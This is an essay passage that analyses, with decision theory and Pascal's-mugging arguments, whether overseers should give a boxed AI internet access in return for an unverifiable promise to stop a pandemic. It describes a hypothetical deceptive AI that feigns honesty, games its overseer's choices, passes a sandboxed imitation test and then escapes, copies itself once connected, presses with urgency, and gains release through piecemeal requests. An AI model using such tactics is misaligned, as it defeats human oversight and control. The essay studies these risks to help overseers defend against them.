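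A heavy-tailed prior, such as the Cauchy distribution, gives extreme values more probability. The Cauchy distribution looks like a bell curve but falls off much more slowly. If it is centred on 0 and half its probability lies between −1 and 1, the chance of a value above 10 is about 3%. The estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 then shrinks to about 0.95, which is nearly a thousand times the previous result. For this prior, larger promises also stay at about 0.95. With even heavier tails, their value would start to rise again.

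The choice is hard to make from experience because extreme outcomes are rare. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) uses medians instead of averages because extremely heavy tails make the averages unrealistically high. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, defends charities that try to prevent human extinction, where the possible benefit really is large but the chance of success is uncertain. A prior that ruled out very large benefits would count against these charities even if they had good evidence.

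Karnofsky's warning about rough estimates still holds, and it matters more when somebody picks the most attractive one. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains why people who choose the option with the highest estimate are usually disappointed, even if their estimates are right on average. Suppose ten plans would save no lives, and the estimates of lives saved have independent errors with a standard deviation of one million. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 million lives on average. An AI that searches thousands of promises for the one most likely to impress the overseer would make this problem much worse.

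Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for Karnofsky and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, accepts expected value as a goal. But he thinks explicit calculations of it usually mislead because they are too hard to do properly. That is a fair criticism of an overseer who multiplies the AI's figure for lives saved by a guess at its honesty. The overseer still has to decide what to do about the pandemic, though, since refusing is also a decision.

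### What refusal costs

If a promise to save 10 million people has a 10% chance of being true, overseers who refuse such promises give up an average of a million lives per refusal. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs in only one direction. The deaths that follow a refusal are permanent too, so an overseer can't defend refusing just by saying that connecting the AI would be irreversible.

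An overseer who ignored every claim that nobody can check would also ignore true warnings. Suppose an AI sends 100 such warnings, five of them true, and that a precaution would save 10,000 lives each time the warning is true. Ignoring them all would lose 50,000 lives. If each precaution requires money and effort equivalent to 100 lives, all 100 precautions together require the equivalent of only 10,000 lives. The overseer should therefore take them all, even though 95 of the warnings are false.

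This is a strong argument for acting on warnings, but not for granting the connection. The precautions are worth taking because each mistake does so little harm. After a warning about a pandemic, a government could test sewage for unfamiliar viruses, stock up on masks and prepare vaccine factories without giving the AI anything. This would achieve something for an honest AI that wants to save lives, without letting out a deceptive one that wants to escape.

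The case for connecting the AI is strongest if the pandemic would spread too fast for people to stop it by following the AI's written advice. Supporters of connection are right that refusing is the worse bet if the stakes are equal and the overseer is 60% sure that the promise is true. But they still have to show how an overseer could justifiably be 60% sure, when a deceptive AI would say the same things as an honest one.

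### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a similar problem in economics, which is whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows what preserving it would be worth. A government that waits can still clear a forest for farms later, but once it has cleared the forest, it can't restore it if scientists discover that one of the plants could have cured a disease.

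The OECD guide *Quasi-option value* gives a numerical example of a government deciding whether to preserve or clear a forest. If the government waits to learn the forest's value, clearing it yields 140 in total either way, while preserving it yields 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it turns out to be worth little. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. Committing now to preserve the forest forever yields 190 on average. Waiting and then taking the better choice yields the average of 320 and 140, which is 230, so the chance to learn before choosing is worth 40 more than the commitment.

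Fisher and Krutilla (1983) prove in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* that this gain is never negative in their model. After learning the forest's value, the government can always make the choice it would have made without knowing it, and sometimes it can make a better one. A government that overlooks this gain will clear forests too readily.

The result depends on people being able to learn without acting, and OECD states that delay gains nothing if it can't reduce the uncertainty. Fisher and Krutilla assume that biologists can study the forest's plants without clearing it. The pandemic promise only partly fits that assumption. While the overseer waits, epidemiologists may learn whether a pandemic is coming, but nobody will learn how the AI behaves when connected. If people can learn only by acting, Fisher and Krutilla accept that some development may be worthwhile as an experiment,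 even if it turns out to be a mistake.

A government can experiment on one part of a forest and leave the rest alone. Fisher and Krutilla point out that nobody can divide the atmosphere this way, and that some harm appears too late for the experiment to be useful. The gases in old refrigerators damage the ozone layer only after they leak from scrapped machines, and the resulting skin cancers appear later still. The internet is more like the atmosphere than a forest. An AI with a brief connection might copy itself to other computers and behave well for years, so a short trial could do lasting harm without revealing it.

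Waiting can also do harm. If infections double every five days, a delay of 15 days multiplies them by eight. The OECD says that in climate policy, acting early may mean spending money that can't be recovered, while waiting may allow warming that can't be reversed. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that reversibility is a matter of degree, and that people who wait may miss their only opportunity. The overseer should therefore ask what new evidence is likely to arrive, how soon, and whether it could change the decision.

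### What a test is worth

An overseer can sometimes buy evidence instead of waiting for it. Suppose the promise has a 10% chance of being true, and that connecting the AI would gain 100 if it is true and lose 100 if it is false. A test costs 2, and a true promise always passes. The overseer will connect the AI only if its promise passes. The value of the test depends on how many false promises also pass:

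| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Connect without testing | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 | −80 |
| Refuse without testing | No gain or loss | 0 |
| Test that passes no false promises | 0.1 × 100 − 2 | 8 |
| Test that passes 5% of false promises | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 − 2 | 3.5 |
| Test that passes 10% of false promises | 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 − 2 | −1 |

If the promise passed the least accurate of these tests, the chance that it is true would rise to about 53%, enough to justify connecting the AI. But the test improves the decision by only 1 on average, which is less than the loss from running it, so the overseer should skip the test and refuse to connect the AI. At these stakes, a test is worth running only if fewer than about 9% of false promises pass it.

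A slow test is worth less. If the pandemic spreads during the test and the gain from a true promise falls from 100 to 60, the perfect test is still worth 4, but the test that passes 5% of false promises is worth −0.5.

Testing can be worthwhile even for an overseer who accepts the argument for connecting the AI. If the benefit is 10,000 and everything else is unchanged, connecting it at once has an expected value of 910. Using the test that passes 5% of false promises raises this to 993.5. Testing first is therefore better if the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 8%. A huge promise is a reason to do more testing, as long as there is time.

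It is hard to find a test that few deceptive AIs would pass. The overseer could connect the AI to an imitation of the internet, but an AI that recognised the imitation could behave well until it reached the real one. A laboratory can test a vaccine the AI designed much more reliably, but a pass shows only that the AI can design vaccines, which a capable deceptive AI could also do.

### Rules for promises nobody can check

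The overseer should first ask the AI for its design instead of giving it the access it wants. If the AI knows how to stop the pandemic, it can describe the vaccine, the factories needed to make it and the order in which to vaccinate people. Laboratories can test the vaccine, and governments can carry out the plan. An AI that insists on doing everything itself should have to explain which step people couldn't do. Under this rule, people lose any benefit that depends on the AI's speed. The design could also still hide a harm, and if governments gave the vaccine to everyone, it could hurt more people than the pandemic.

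An overseer can split the promise into parts and check some of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a pandemic is coming, a 50% chance that the AI could stop one, and a 20% chance that an AI able to stop it would do so without causing other harm. The chance that the whole promise is true is then 9%. If epidemiologists confirm the danger and experiments prove that the AI has the ability, the chance rises to 20%. It can't rise further without evidence about what the AI would do once connected.

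As with other questions for an AI, the overseer should prefer steps that people can reverse. Doctors could bring the AI recent infection figures on a disk and carry out its advice by hand. The hospital could stop following advice that turns out badly, though nobody could take the figures back. An overseer could also release the AI without deciding to, by allowing fresh data in May, laboratory equipment in June and a filtered connection in July. The overseer should therefore judge each request together with everything already granted.

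Urgency is a reason to look for evidence outside the box. Bostrom's mugger says he has to leave just as Pascal begins to have doubts, and a deceptive AI would also benefit if the overseer had no time to check. Suppose 20% of honest AIs making such a promise would demand an answer within the hour, compared with 80% of dishonest ones. An overseer who had put the chance that the AI was honest at 10% should then lower it to about 3% after such a demand. Some real emergencies leave little time, so the overseer shouldn't treat urgency as proof of lying.

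The overseer can often check a claim about a pandemic quickly, because a real pandemic leaves traces that hospitals and laboratories can find. If an AI whose data end in March says in June that people will start dying tomorrow, the overseer should ask what evidence supports so precise a date. A vague answer would suggest that the AI is bluffing. If the answer is specific, epidemiologists will know where to look.

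The overseer should also decide how to respond before the AI makes any promise. One of Yudkowsky's readers observed that anyone known to give in to large enough numbers will face endless demands. An overseer who connects any AI whose promise looks good enough would let out every deceptive AI that understood this rule. People are also likely to judge more calmly before they talk to an AI that may be more persuasive than any human they have met.

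Planning ahead doesn't solve the mugger's puzzle if the plan is still to maximise expected value. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story with a friend, Arnauld, who advises Pascal to plan for the next mugger and allow for mistakes in his own estimates. In one example, Pascal expects errors of about three orders of magnitude and learns that he should divide an estimate of 10⁻¹² by 225. He should then refuse an offer that seems to return 100 times its cost, but still accept one that seems to return 1,000 times.

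In another example, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal's guess about which kind he has met is no better than random. Each mugger offers a reward whose expected value would be 1.5 wallets if Pascal's guess were right. Because the guess tells him nothing, Pascal should use the average chance, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. If he guesses the higher chance, the offer is worth only about 0.75 wallets, so he should refuse. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise 10,000 times as much, which makes the offer worth over 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to pay the muggers who seem less honest.

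An overseer can avoid this by adopting a rule that the size of an unchecked promise never counts as a reason for access. The rule could list the evidence that would justify each step and the people who must approve it. For example, confirmed infections could justify sending the AI fresh data. People who haven't spoken to the AI should approve any change to the rule, so that the AI can't persuade them to weaken it.

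Overseers who follow such a rule will sometimes refuse an honest AI. In the example with equal stakes and a 10% chance that the AI is telling the truth, refusing gives up an expected benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 90. If the overseers had good evidence that most AIs making such promises were honest, the same calculation would favour connecting them, and keeping the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented.
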